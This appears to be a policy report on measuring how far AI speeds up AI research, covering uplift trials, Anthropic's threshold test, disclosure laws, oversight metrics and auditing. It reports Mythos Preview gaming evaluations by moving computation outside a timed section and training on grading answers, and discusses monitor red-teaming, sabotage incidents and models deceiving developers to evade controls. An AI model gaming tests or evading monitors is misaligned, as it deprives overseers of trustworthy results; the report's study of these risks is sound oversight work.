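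Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken.

A laboratory that ran this trial on its own staff would face the same problems, and the people who gained most from AI would be the least willing to work without it. The comparison group is also changing. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who depend on AI are slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. A trial could then show a large gain from AI partly because engineers had become worse at working without it.

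Surveys avoid these difficulties, but the way they define productivity can halve the answer. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, most of them outside the leading laboratories. It asked separately about the speed of their work and about its value to them, their team or their managers. The median gain was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times on three questions about value. Respondents answered one question about value for three dates, with medians of 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027.

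Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was not representative. METR also examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who know about the 2025 trial, gave lower answers than any other group. They may be better calibrated, but METR also considers it possible that they overcorrected or have jobs that AI helps with less.

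Rising estimates are still somewhat informative. According to a comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic's staff reported a mean gain of about 2.5 times with Claude Opus 4.6, and individual estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8. In the later poll, the figure for Mythos Preview was 4. If people always exaggerated by the same proportion, the increase would be real even though both figures were too high. But people probably exaggerate more as they move into work that AI makes easy, so some of the increase may not be real.

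### The twofold test

A model crosses one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, compressing roughly two years of AI R&D into one. Anthropic specifies in the Mythos Preview card that only acceleration attributable to AI counts, so a company that doubled its pace by buying chips would not meet the second condition.

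The test begins with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic plots the scores of its best models over time, picks a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after. If the second line is steeper, staff investigate the cause. Otherwise, Anthropic concludes that AI has not accelerated progress.

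This method can miss AI's contribution when progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose ideas become so hard to find that the index would rise at half its old rate without AI, but AI doubles that rate. The line stays straight, so the company finds no acceleration. A comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 4.7, whose score was close to the old trend. If Anthropic trained it on outputs from Mythos Preview, AI may have kept progress on trend when it would otherwise have slowed.

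For Mythos Preview, the second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the breakpoint. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the index's slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6. The larger ratio depends almost entirely on two models, which Anthropic announced two months apart. The essay roughly estimates from the graph that the score rose eight points in that time, a rate of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the second model two months later, the rate would have been 24.

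Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was only about one point above the old trend. That suggests that Mythos Preview was an exceptional model more than that development had sped up. But Opus 4.7 had little time to benefit from Mythos Preview's help, and the next models would provide a better test. Anthropic's trend line also includes only models that set a new high, so it would leave out a weaker model released later.

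The choice of benchmarks adds further uncertainty, and Anthropic considers it the method's greatest weakness. The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found the jump less impressive. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes an apparent error in his conversion, because his figure for one older Claude model does not match the public one. Even if the conversion is correct, it is hard to use his result against Anthropic's, because simply rescaling the scores does not change how sharply the line through them bends. The public scale does add a comparison with other companies' models, but Mythos Preview could be close to the industry's trend and still be a sharp acceleration for Anthropic, if Anthropic had been behind and caught up.

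Anthropic decided, with moderately less confidence than before, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. In July 2026 it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5. That autumn METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration and attributed most of it to AI, which implies that AI had raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the old one. That range is below the threshold, but the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in Anthropic's own slope estimates.

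### What caused the jump

Benjamin Todd's essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives four possible explanations for the Mythos Preview result. It might be chance, which includes Anthropic catching up after its models had lagged. Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Models might have acquired general skills that help with every long task, in which case the faster trend should continue. Or AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thinks chance and compute are the most plausible explanations.

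The size of the jump is strong evidence against AI help as the main cause. Anthropic seemed to have made six months of progress in two, three times the usual pace. In Greenblatt's model, tripling overall progress requires speeding up labour by a factor of about 12, or about 7 with the higher exponent. Staff estimated that the models available while Anthropic was developing Mythos Preview sped up their work by a factor of 2.5, which was probably too high. Using an estimate of 1.6, Todd calculates that AI made overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

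Compute could account for all of it. Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that the model is about five times larger. A fivefold increase in training compute is 2.3 doublings. At the past rate of 4.5 points per doubling on the public index, that would add about 10 points, more than the essay's estimate of eight from the graph. Anthropic's index has a different scale, so the comparison is only approximate. Greenblatt has guessed that the training run used about 10^27 operations, which would be close to the long-run industry trend but could still have been an unusual increase for Anthropic.

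After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic instead attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence and the hardest to support in public, because the details were sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information. Interviews can establish who had an idea, but they are worse at showing how many failed ideas the team tried first, or whether AI had saved enough time on experiments for the team to try the successful one.

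Anthropic also argued that if AI had caused the jump, the responsible model would be an earlier one, not the one under assessment. Greenblatt finds this backward, because if a weaker model had already accelerated research, a stronger one should accelerate it more. The delay implied by Anthropic's argument is real, though, because a model's help with research shows up in the scores of its successors. A company that waits for the trend line to bend may already have been using the responsible model for months.

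### When the tests run out

Anthropic used to rule out dangerous acceleration more simply, by checking that its models failed at a set of research tasks. Mythos Preview exceeded top human performance on every one of these tasks. On one, it made a low-level program for chips run about 399 times as fast. Anthropic equates a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of expert work. It concluded that it could no longer use the tasks to tell whether a model was below the threshold.

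High scores have also become less trustworthy. When asked to speed up training code, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. In a forecasting task, it found the answers used for grading and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these attempts from the final scores. Monitors who count research results produced by AI agents would need similar checks, because a result obtained through a loophole can look like a discovery.

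Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. A single score that averages the two could rise quickly even if models improved little at the work that delays real projects.

Time horizons have also reached the limits of the available tests. METR's horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours, which was about as much as METR's tasks could measure. The longest task took 30 hours. Estimates beyond that range depend on extrapolation. Starting from Anthropic's index, Todd put the horizon at about 40 hours, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* put it at 87.

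The problem had begun with the previous generation. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. Harder tasks would help for a while, but they are expensive to calibrate because METR has to measure how long people take to do them, and engineers used to AI no longer provide a fair baseline. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, most work that takes people more than 16 hours is not fully self-contained, because it depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and changing goals. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design was never good enough for the importance people attach to it.

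Even a perfect time horizon would measure only what a model can do alone, and it is hard to infer from that how fast a laboratory will work. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 14 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only about one hour at 80 per cent, and even then someone would have to find the failures in one task out of five. Todd infers that researchers could hand over less than half of their work, which by Amdahl's law would make them less than twice as productive.

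### Delay and incentives

Published findings arrive late. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that 186-page document, says Anthropic published it on 14 August and still rated the risk from automated research "low", though with less confidence because its best tests had stopped being informative. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. If progress were ten times as fast as in the past, a month would contain about ten months of progress at the old rate.

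Companies also have reasons to prefer certain answers. A firm that sells coding agents can use a high uplift figure as advertising, but it benefits from a low estimate of acceleration if crossing a threshold would oblige it to do more. Anthropic's April figures, a fourfold uplift for people and a less than twofold acceleration of progress, served both interests. That is not evidence that the figures were wrong, since compute limits how much uplift speeds up progress, but it is a reason for someone outside the company to check the conversion from uplift to acceleration.

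A survey's design can unintentionally bias its results. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report describes a questionnaire about Opus 4.6 that 16 employees answered. It opened with a statement that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out. The most reassuring answer on whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50 per cent, so a respondent who thought the chance was 45 per cent would give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Anthropic contacted the five people who gave more worrying answers to ask for clarification, but nobody asked the others whether they had been too optimistic. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard.

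METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the company. METR had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it could automate a key field of research. Neither kind of evidence is available for a model that stays inside the company unless examiners get access to it.

Having AI do the assessment introduces another kind of bias. Anthropic used Claude to find and summarise examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes, and people then checked the examples. Checking removes false examples but does not find the mistakes Claude missed. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index has a similar weakness, which the company could reduce by keeping one version of the rating model unchanged for years.

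Todd prefers revenue as an indicator because it is harder to inflate than benchmark scores. By his count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. He also watches the rental price of AI chips, which had been falling by about 30 per cent a year and then rose by 30 per cent in four months. Both indicators show that AI has become more useful to buyers, but not that it has made AI research faster. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers would bring in no revenue.

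### A better combination

A laboratory would learn most by measuring its research productivity directly and testing separately whether AI caused any change. It can measure output by recording how much training compute it needs to reach a fixed level of performance, at several model sizes so that it doesn't mistake gains from scale for better algorithms. It can measure inputs by adding up its spending on staff, experiments and AI systems that do research, then adjusting for changes in price. If spending triples while the average price of these inputs falls by a fifth, research effort has grown 3.75-fold. METR recommends that Anthropic track both algorithmic efficiency and spending on inputs.

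Comparing research effort with the improvement it produces would show whether each unit of effort now brings more improvement than before. Cunningham and colleagues name these figures among the largest gaps in public knowledge, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. The comparison would still not separate AI's help from the rising difficulty of the work, because the two effects can offset each other.

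That requires a trial, which could be run without taking AI away from anyone. A laboratory could randomly give some teams its newest model and leave the others with the previous one for a few weeks. Engineers who would refuse to work without AI might accept the older model, which would avoid most of the selection that spoiled METR's second trial. The trial would also measure how much research productivity rises when the model improves, which is the quantity that matters for the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a threshold of about 15 per cent per index point, so a model two points better would have to make teams about 32 per cent more productive to reach it.

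Fixed tasks could supplement such a trial at low cost. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes having people do a standard set of 50 one-hour tasks with each new coding agent. This would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research. Different people would do the tasks each time so that nobody benefits from having seen them. Tasks this short leave out most research judgement, so the laboratory should also ask managers how much more valuable their teams' work has become. METR recommends asking managers rather than individual staff because managers come closer to making decisions about what AI help is worth.

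The main obstacle to the team trial is how large it would need to be. METR's second study had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and the narrower of its two confidence intervals was still 24 percentage points wide. Detecting a gain of 15 per cent would take more people or more time, and a team's research output varies more than the time it takes to fix a bug. A company with thousands of technical staff could run the trial, but it would have to keep its best model from part of its workforce while competing with rivals.

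## What laboratories disclose and what the law requires

A laboratory that measured its own acceleration well could still keep the results private. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published figures on automated research in September 2026, but each used its own definitions and either could stop publishing. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found no systematic reporting on AI's share of research work, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas improve models.

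Laws in California, New York and the European Union require developers to report on dangerous models, including some they never release. These laws address catastrophic risk and do not require the figures that would show whether AI is speeding up AI research.

### What an outsider would need to know

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to track the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the "oversight gap". This gap is the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Some metrics are benchmarks, staff surveys and trials like those laboratories already run. The others would come from accounts, logs and permission systems.

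The cheapest is the share of research spending that goes to compute:

(compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

Compute's share of research spending should rise as AI takes over work from people. Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on research staff and $2 billion on compute for research. Compute's share is then 67 per cent. If the company spends another $2 billion on chips, the share rises to 80 per cent, whether it uses them for AI researchers or for a bigger training run. A change in chip prices would also change the share. Companies already collect the necessary figures for budgets and taxes, but the share alone is weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over.

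Much of the ambiguity would disappear with a breakdown of compute by use, covering training, experiments, evaluation, the company's own AI agents and service to customers. Companies track most of this for planning, and a classifier could label the jobs on a cluster and the agents' logs. If the company's own agents use a fast-growing share of compute while customers' use grows slowly, automation is a better explanation than general growth. The breakdown can mislead when models become more efficient, because the same amount of AI labour then needs fewer chips. It is also one of the most sensitive figures, since it would show rivals how much compute a company has and how the company uses it. Many leading developers stopped disclosing even the compute for their main training runs in 2024.

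Staff numbers are less sensitive, and outsiders can estimate them from sites such as LinkedIn. Automation should eventually reduce staff numbers, but until then AI may make each researcher more valuable, so a company could keep hiring while AI took over most of its research.

A company could track how its researchers spend their time by installing software that classifies the activity on their screens, such as writing code, designing experiments, directing an AI agent or checking its output. A shift toward directing and checking agents would be better evidence of automation than any benchmark score. However, someone would have to build the software, and staff may object to the surveillance. The software would also miss thinking done away from the screen, and it couldn't tell whether a researcher was reading an agent's output closely or approving it without paying attention.

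Time records also can't show who made a decision. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that staff fill in a short questionnaire when they sign off on an important decision, such as whether to approve a training run or how to divide compute between teams. It would record whether AI supplied the options or the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. OpenAI's count of planning text would miss such cases. Companies would have to agree on which decisions matter, and researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

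Three of the metrics deal with oversight:

- **Permission lists** record which actions AI systems may take and what approval each action needs. They cost little, because a company that uses agents has to set permissions anyway. Actual practice may be looser than the list, if people approve whatever the agents request.
- **Red-team tests** instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or plant a hidden flaw in a copy of the company's systems. The result is the percentage of attempts that the monitors catch. A realistic copy is expensive, and the test does not show whether a model would try such things without the instruction.
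- **Retrospectives** take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses and record what review each piece received, what defects emerged later, and when. They come closest to measuring the oversight gap itself, and they take the most work. They can count only the defects that somebody eventually finds, and checks designed for human mistakes may miss the mistakes that AI makes.

The incident metric counts real attempts by AI systems to subvert research, for example by manipulating an evaluation. Each record would describe the task, the model's autonomy, how staff discovered the attempt, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. The raw count is hard to interpret because it rises when monitoring improves and falls when models get better at hiding their attempts. It also depends on how many actions the agents take. A count of 100 incidents in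 four billion actions is half the rate of 50 in one billion.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues want monitors to interpret the metrics in combination. For example, more AI involvement in major decisions is more worrying if the defect rate is also rising. Even with the full set, monitors would get late warning, because most of the metrics measure automation that has already happened. If research depended on a single human task, such as setting its direction, automating that task could speed up the whole process while barely changing the metrics.

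### Figures that would identify the constraint

These metrics are better at showing how much AI does than at showing what holds research back. Cunningham and colleagues include a "wish list" of data for that purpose. Its main items, with the question that each would help to answer, are:

| Figure that a laboratory could publish | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | How fast do algorithms improve? |
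| Total R&D spending, with an index of input prices | How much more effort does each improvement take? |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training | Do new algorithms depend on ever larger training runs? |
| Spending on experiment compute, by field and year | Is compute for experiments the bottleneck? |
| Spending on inference compute for research | How much does a better model add to research effort? |
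| Staff by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | How much human labour does research still use? |
| Interviews with staff about where AI falls short | Which tasks remain hard to automate? |
| Spending on data | Is data becoming scarce? |

The price index is hard to construct because chip prices fall quickly while wages do not. No existing index fits AI research, so each laboratory would have to make its own. Outsiders could estimate some of the laboratories' spending on data by looking at the companies that sell it, such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

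The figure for inference compute may be the most valuable, because a simple formula connects it to the strength of the feedback loop. Let *S* be the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers. Let γ (gamma) measure how many extra AI researchers a gain in capability is worth. The response of research effort to capability is then

γ × S

Older estimates imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model that scores one point higher is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. At the higher value, a company would reach the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, about 15 per cent per point, if it spent just over half of its R&D budget on running AI researchers. At the lower value, even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

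These limits are rough, because the estimates of γ combine two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and the formula assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. Even so, knowing what share of its budget a company spends this way would help a great deal in judging whether self-sustaining acceleration is possible. On this model, it would look very unlikely at 5 per cent and would be a real possibility at 60 per cent.

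Neither the wish list nor the 14 metrics include the length of a development cycle. The omission is surprising because elapsed time may be the strongest constraint at first and is easy to record. A company could report when each large training run began and ended, and when it began using the finished model to develop the successor.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than a set amount of compute and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of its models.

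Every three months, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose "another reasonable schedule", including a longer one, if it tells the office in writing.

This duty covers research automation only indirectly. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A laboratory whose research had become five times faster would have to report the speed-up only if its own assessment tied it to one of these dangers.

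The public learns even less. Developers must publish a transparency report when they make a new model available to third parties, but not for a model they keep inside the company. According to a bill analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a small sum for companies of this size. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page on the law from the emergency office Cal OES, links to the portal where companies file the summaries.

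Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if they cause harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even without harm, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that falsified a few experiments might not meet these conditions. The incident metric would include such near misses, which are probably more common than disasters and more useful as a warning.

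The office must publish anonymized information about these incidents every year from January 2027, according to another bill analysis from the California Legislature. The state's Department of Technology must review developments in AI on the same schedule. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invites public comments on who and what the law should cover, so outsiders can regularly argue for changes.

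Employees are another possible source of information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A large developer must also give them an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and monthly updates on its response. The protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. A researcher who could report only that progress had become alarmingly fast might not be protected.

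### New York

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) closely resembles California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026. The final version moved closer to California's law and gave a new office in the Department of Financial Services the power to make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

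Large developers will send this office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports will be exempt from New York's public records law, according to IRMI's legal summary, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office will publish anonymized information about incidents each year from 2028. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections like California's in New York's law.

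New York also requires developers to identify themselves. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The developers also share the cost of running the office, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. California has no such register of developers.

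The statement must contain whatever information the office requires, so the office might be able to ask for figures on automated research without a new law. A company could argue that these figures go beyond the purpose of the statement. Asking how the company divides its compute would be a modest start.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and an official code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply. Signatories with the most capable models write a high-level safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model they place on the market.

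The code comes closer than either American law to covering research automation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a provision that requires the model report to describe how the company uses the model, including in the "development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The provision does not specify what the description must contain, so a company could write that its agents help with coding and evaluation without revealing whether they do 5 per cent of the research or 90 per cent.

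It is unclear whether a model that never leaves the company needs such a report. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper argue that its exemption for scientific research does not extend to commercial model development. They also cite a recital in the law's preamble that treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most models that do research inside a company would meet this description.

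Yet Kwon and Casper also conclude that for purely internal systems the regulator would mainly receive the high-level framework, because the duty to file a model report begins when a model goes on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital: if it makes an internal model count as on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. Nobody has tested the question, and a company with a powerful internal model has reason to prefer the narrower reading.

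The EU requires companies to update a model report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gets new tools or more inference compute, but sets no fixed quarterly deadline. Companies must also report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life, even if they never release the model.

### What the laws leave out

All these rules leave important judgements to the developer. California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough for the company to call material.

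Regulators also receive summaries without the underlying data, and Kwon and Casper found no way under either state law to check those summaries against what happens inside the company. The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would go further by letting the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which it defines as release outside the company. The department would also have to know that an internal model existed before it could request anything about it.

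The deadlines assume that AI progress will continue at roughly its present pace. If progress became ten times as fast, each interval would contain ten times as much of it:

| Duty | Interval | Equivalent at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Report an incident in New York | 72 hours | 1 month |
| Report an incident in California | 15 days | 5 months |
| Publish a material change to the safety framework | 30 days | 10 months |
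| Summarize risks from internal use | 3 months | 2.5 years |
| Review the safety framework | 1 year | 10 years |
| Renew registration in New York | 2 years | 20 years |

Quarterly reports would also be slow to show such an acceleration. In the worked example where software progress reaches ten times its starting pace after 17 months, a company that reported every three months would file its fifth report in month 15, when the pace would be a little under five times the starting one. If a regulator took two months to read that report and respond, the pace would by then have more than doubled, to about ten times. The sixth report would be due a month later, when the pace would be close to 20 times if the equation still held.

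Monthly reports would help, but a schedule tied to progress would be better because reports would become more frequent as progress sped up. For example, a company could report each time the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell by half. A numerical trigger would also leave less room for argument than one based on "material" change, as long as the company measured efficiency honestly and did not postpone the test.

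### Proposals for better reporting

Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report benchmark scores for their internal models after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Their wider proposal covers what internal models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards it has and who is responsible. For example, a company would state how long its agents usually work without human direction, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews.

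Charnock and colleagues also define internal deployment more broadly than Kwon and Casper, who count a system only if it is available exclusively inside the company. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. This definition is better for monitoring automated research because a company may give its own copy of a public model fewer restrictions and far more access, and the reports should continue to cover that copy after the public version goes on sale.

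The proposal would be more useful for judging whether internal models are safe than for detecting acceleration. A regulator could learn that people review every important change and that the monitors work well, but not that research had become three times faster. Cunningham and colleagues' list would reveal more about the pace of research but almost nothing about safeguards. Both include inference compute, which is also among the 14 metrics and is close to one of RAND's missing figures. If a government could require only one new number, the share of R&D compute used to run AI researchers would be a good choice.

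Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. They recommend starting with AI's role in major decisions, subversion incidents, the division of compute, and compute's share of spending. Industry totals would protect individual companies but could hide a sharp acceleration at one of them. If one of five equally large companies tripled its pace while the others stayed level, the average would rise by only 40 per cent. Regulators therefore need each company's figures, even if the public sees only the total.

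### Objections

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A breakdown of compute could reveal that a large training run had started, months before the product appeared. A description of how agents work could expose a valuable method, and details of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish only broad summaries and give the details to regulators, or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements. They would also let companies delay publishing some facts, such as how an internal model is related to the public ones.

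Delaying publication answers most of the concern about trade secrets, but it works poorly for figures about speed. If a company publishes its compute split six months late, the public will learn about an acceleration only after much of it has happened. Regulators would have to receive the current figures and keep them secure, because a government office that held the research plans of every leading laboratory would be an attractive target for spies.

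Disclosure might also make the race worse. If one company announced that it had moved half its compute to AI systems that do research, its rivals could feel pressure to follow. Confidential reporting reduces this danger but does not remove it, since companies already boast about automation when it helps them attract customers and staff.

Reporting spending shares and staff numbers takes almost no work, while retrospectives and controlled trials take months of skilled work. Charnock and colleagues think regular benchmark reports would not burden companies much, because companies already publish such scores when they release a model. The scores will probably become less informative each year as models reach the maximum scores on the tests, so a regulator should ask for accounting figures first.

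False or selective figures are a more serious problem. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that a company could understate automation because it feared government intervention. It could do this without lying, by classifying the compute for its research agents as general infrastructure or counting a quick click of approval as human review. Common definitions would help, and so would several figures that can be checked against one another. For example, if researchers said they had almost stopped writing code while the company reported no growth in its use of AI agents, the discrepancy would need an explanation.

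Existing laws do little to deter such manipulation. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A misleading figure for AI's share of research might not count as a statement about either subject. A company that redacts a document it has to publish must keep the redacted information for five years, so an investigator could examine it later. This duty does not cover the experiment logs and accounts that would show how fast the research had been going.

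## Auditors, embedded evaluators and government supervisors

A regulator who receives a company's figure for AI's share of research still has to decide whether to believe it. Someone has to compare the figure with the company's logs and accounts and talk to the people who do the work. The people with the best access mostly depend on the company, and most of those who are independent have to ask for access. In late 2026 the candidates compared roughly as follows:

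| Who checks | Access | Legal power | Independence | Technical skill | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal risk team | Nearly everything | None | Low | High | Days |
| Employees who report concerns | What their own jobs show them | None, but some have legal protection | Their employer can dismiss them | High | Days, if anyone speaks up |
| Private auditor | What the contract allows | None, unless a law requires the audit | Weak if the client chooses and pays | Varies | Weeks or months |
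| Embedded evaluator | Deep, within agreed limits | None | The company can end the access | High, but few people | Days to notice, longer to publish |
| UK and US government institutes | By agreement with the company | None to compel access | High toward companies, lower toward ministers | High | Weeks |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models | Fines | High | Still building up staff | Slow if a company resists |
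| Standing supervisor (proposed) | Continuous, by law | Could order changes or a halt | High at first, at risk over time | Hard to recruit | Days, if willing to act |

### People inside the company

A company's own risk team can read experiment logs that no outsider has seen and get an answer from a researcher the same day. But the team works for the managers whose plans its findings could delay. It can also overlook weaknesses in systems it sees every day. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

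Other employees may notice a change before the risk team does. An engineer knows when her colleagues have stopped reading the code they approve, even if the company still counts each approval as human review. Her knowledge is useful as a warning only if she tells someone who can act, which can be risky. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that their personal phones would be searched. OpenAI disputed his account.

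Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but staff who believe Balesni will probably say less to evaluators either way. California's whistleblower protection may not cover a warning about speed alone. A law could protect conversations with an approved evaluator on any subject, so employees would not have to judge whether a concern is serious enough to qualify.

### What an audit can establish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how outside auditors could check AI companies' safety and security claims. The paper's 48 contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, two groups that would get work from the audits it recommends. It defines four levels of assurance, with very rough costs:

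| Level | Length | Main evidence | Cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, compute records, interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs |
| 3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
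| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion nobody has thought of |

In January 2026 the best existing audits reached level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected level 3 to become feasible in early 2027 at the earliest, and level 4 late that year.

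Level 2 is the lowest level at which an auditor would see how a company divides its compute, and so could check what share runs AI researchers. But at this level the auditor assumes the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. A company that wanted to understate automation could leave some of its clusters out of the records. Level 3 would make this much harder, because the auditor would account for all the company's chips.

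The proposed audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. They do not cover the pace of research, so an auditor would examine it only where a safety claim depends on it. Anthropic makes such a claim when it states that AI has not doubled its rate of progress. If a company made no claim about its speed, the auditor would have nothing to verify, so a rule requiring audits would also have to require companies to make one.

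An audit of automated research would go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose certificates that state the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change. For example, a certificate of "no major acceleration" could lapse if the share of compute used by AI researchers rose by a quarter. They also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors already do.

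### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part from 16 February to 16 March. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how staff used the models. Because all four took part, an unfavourable finding was less likely to put any one of them at a disadvantage.

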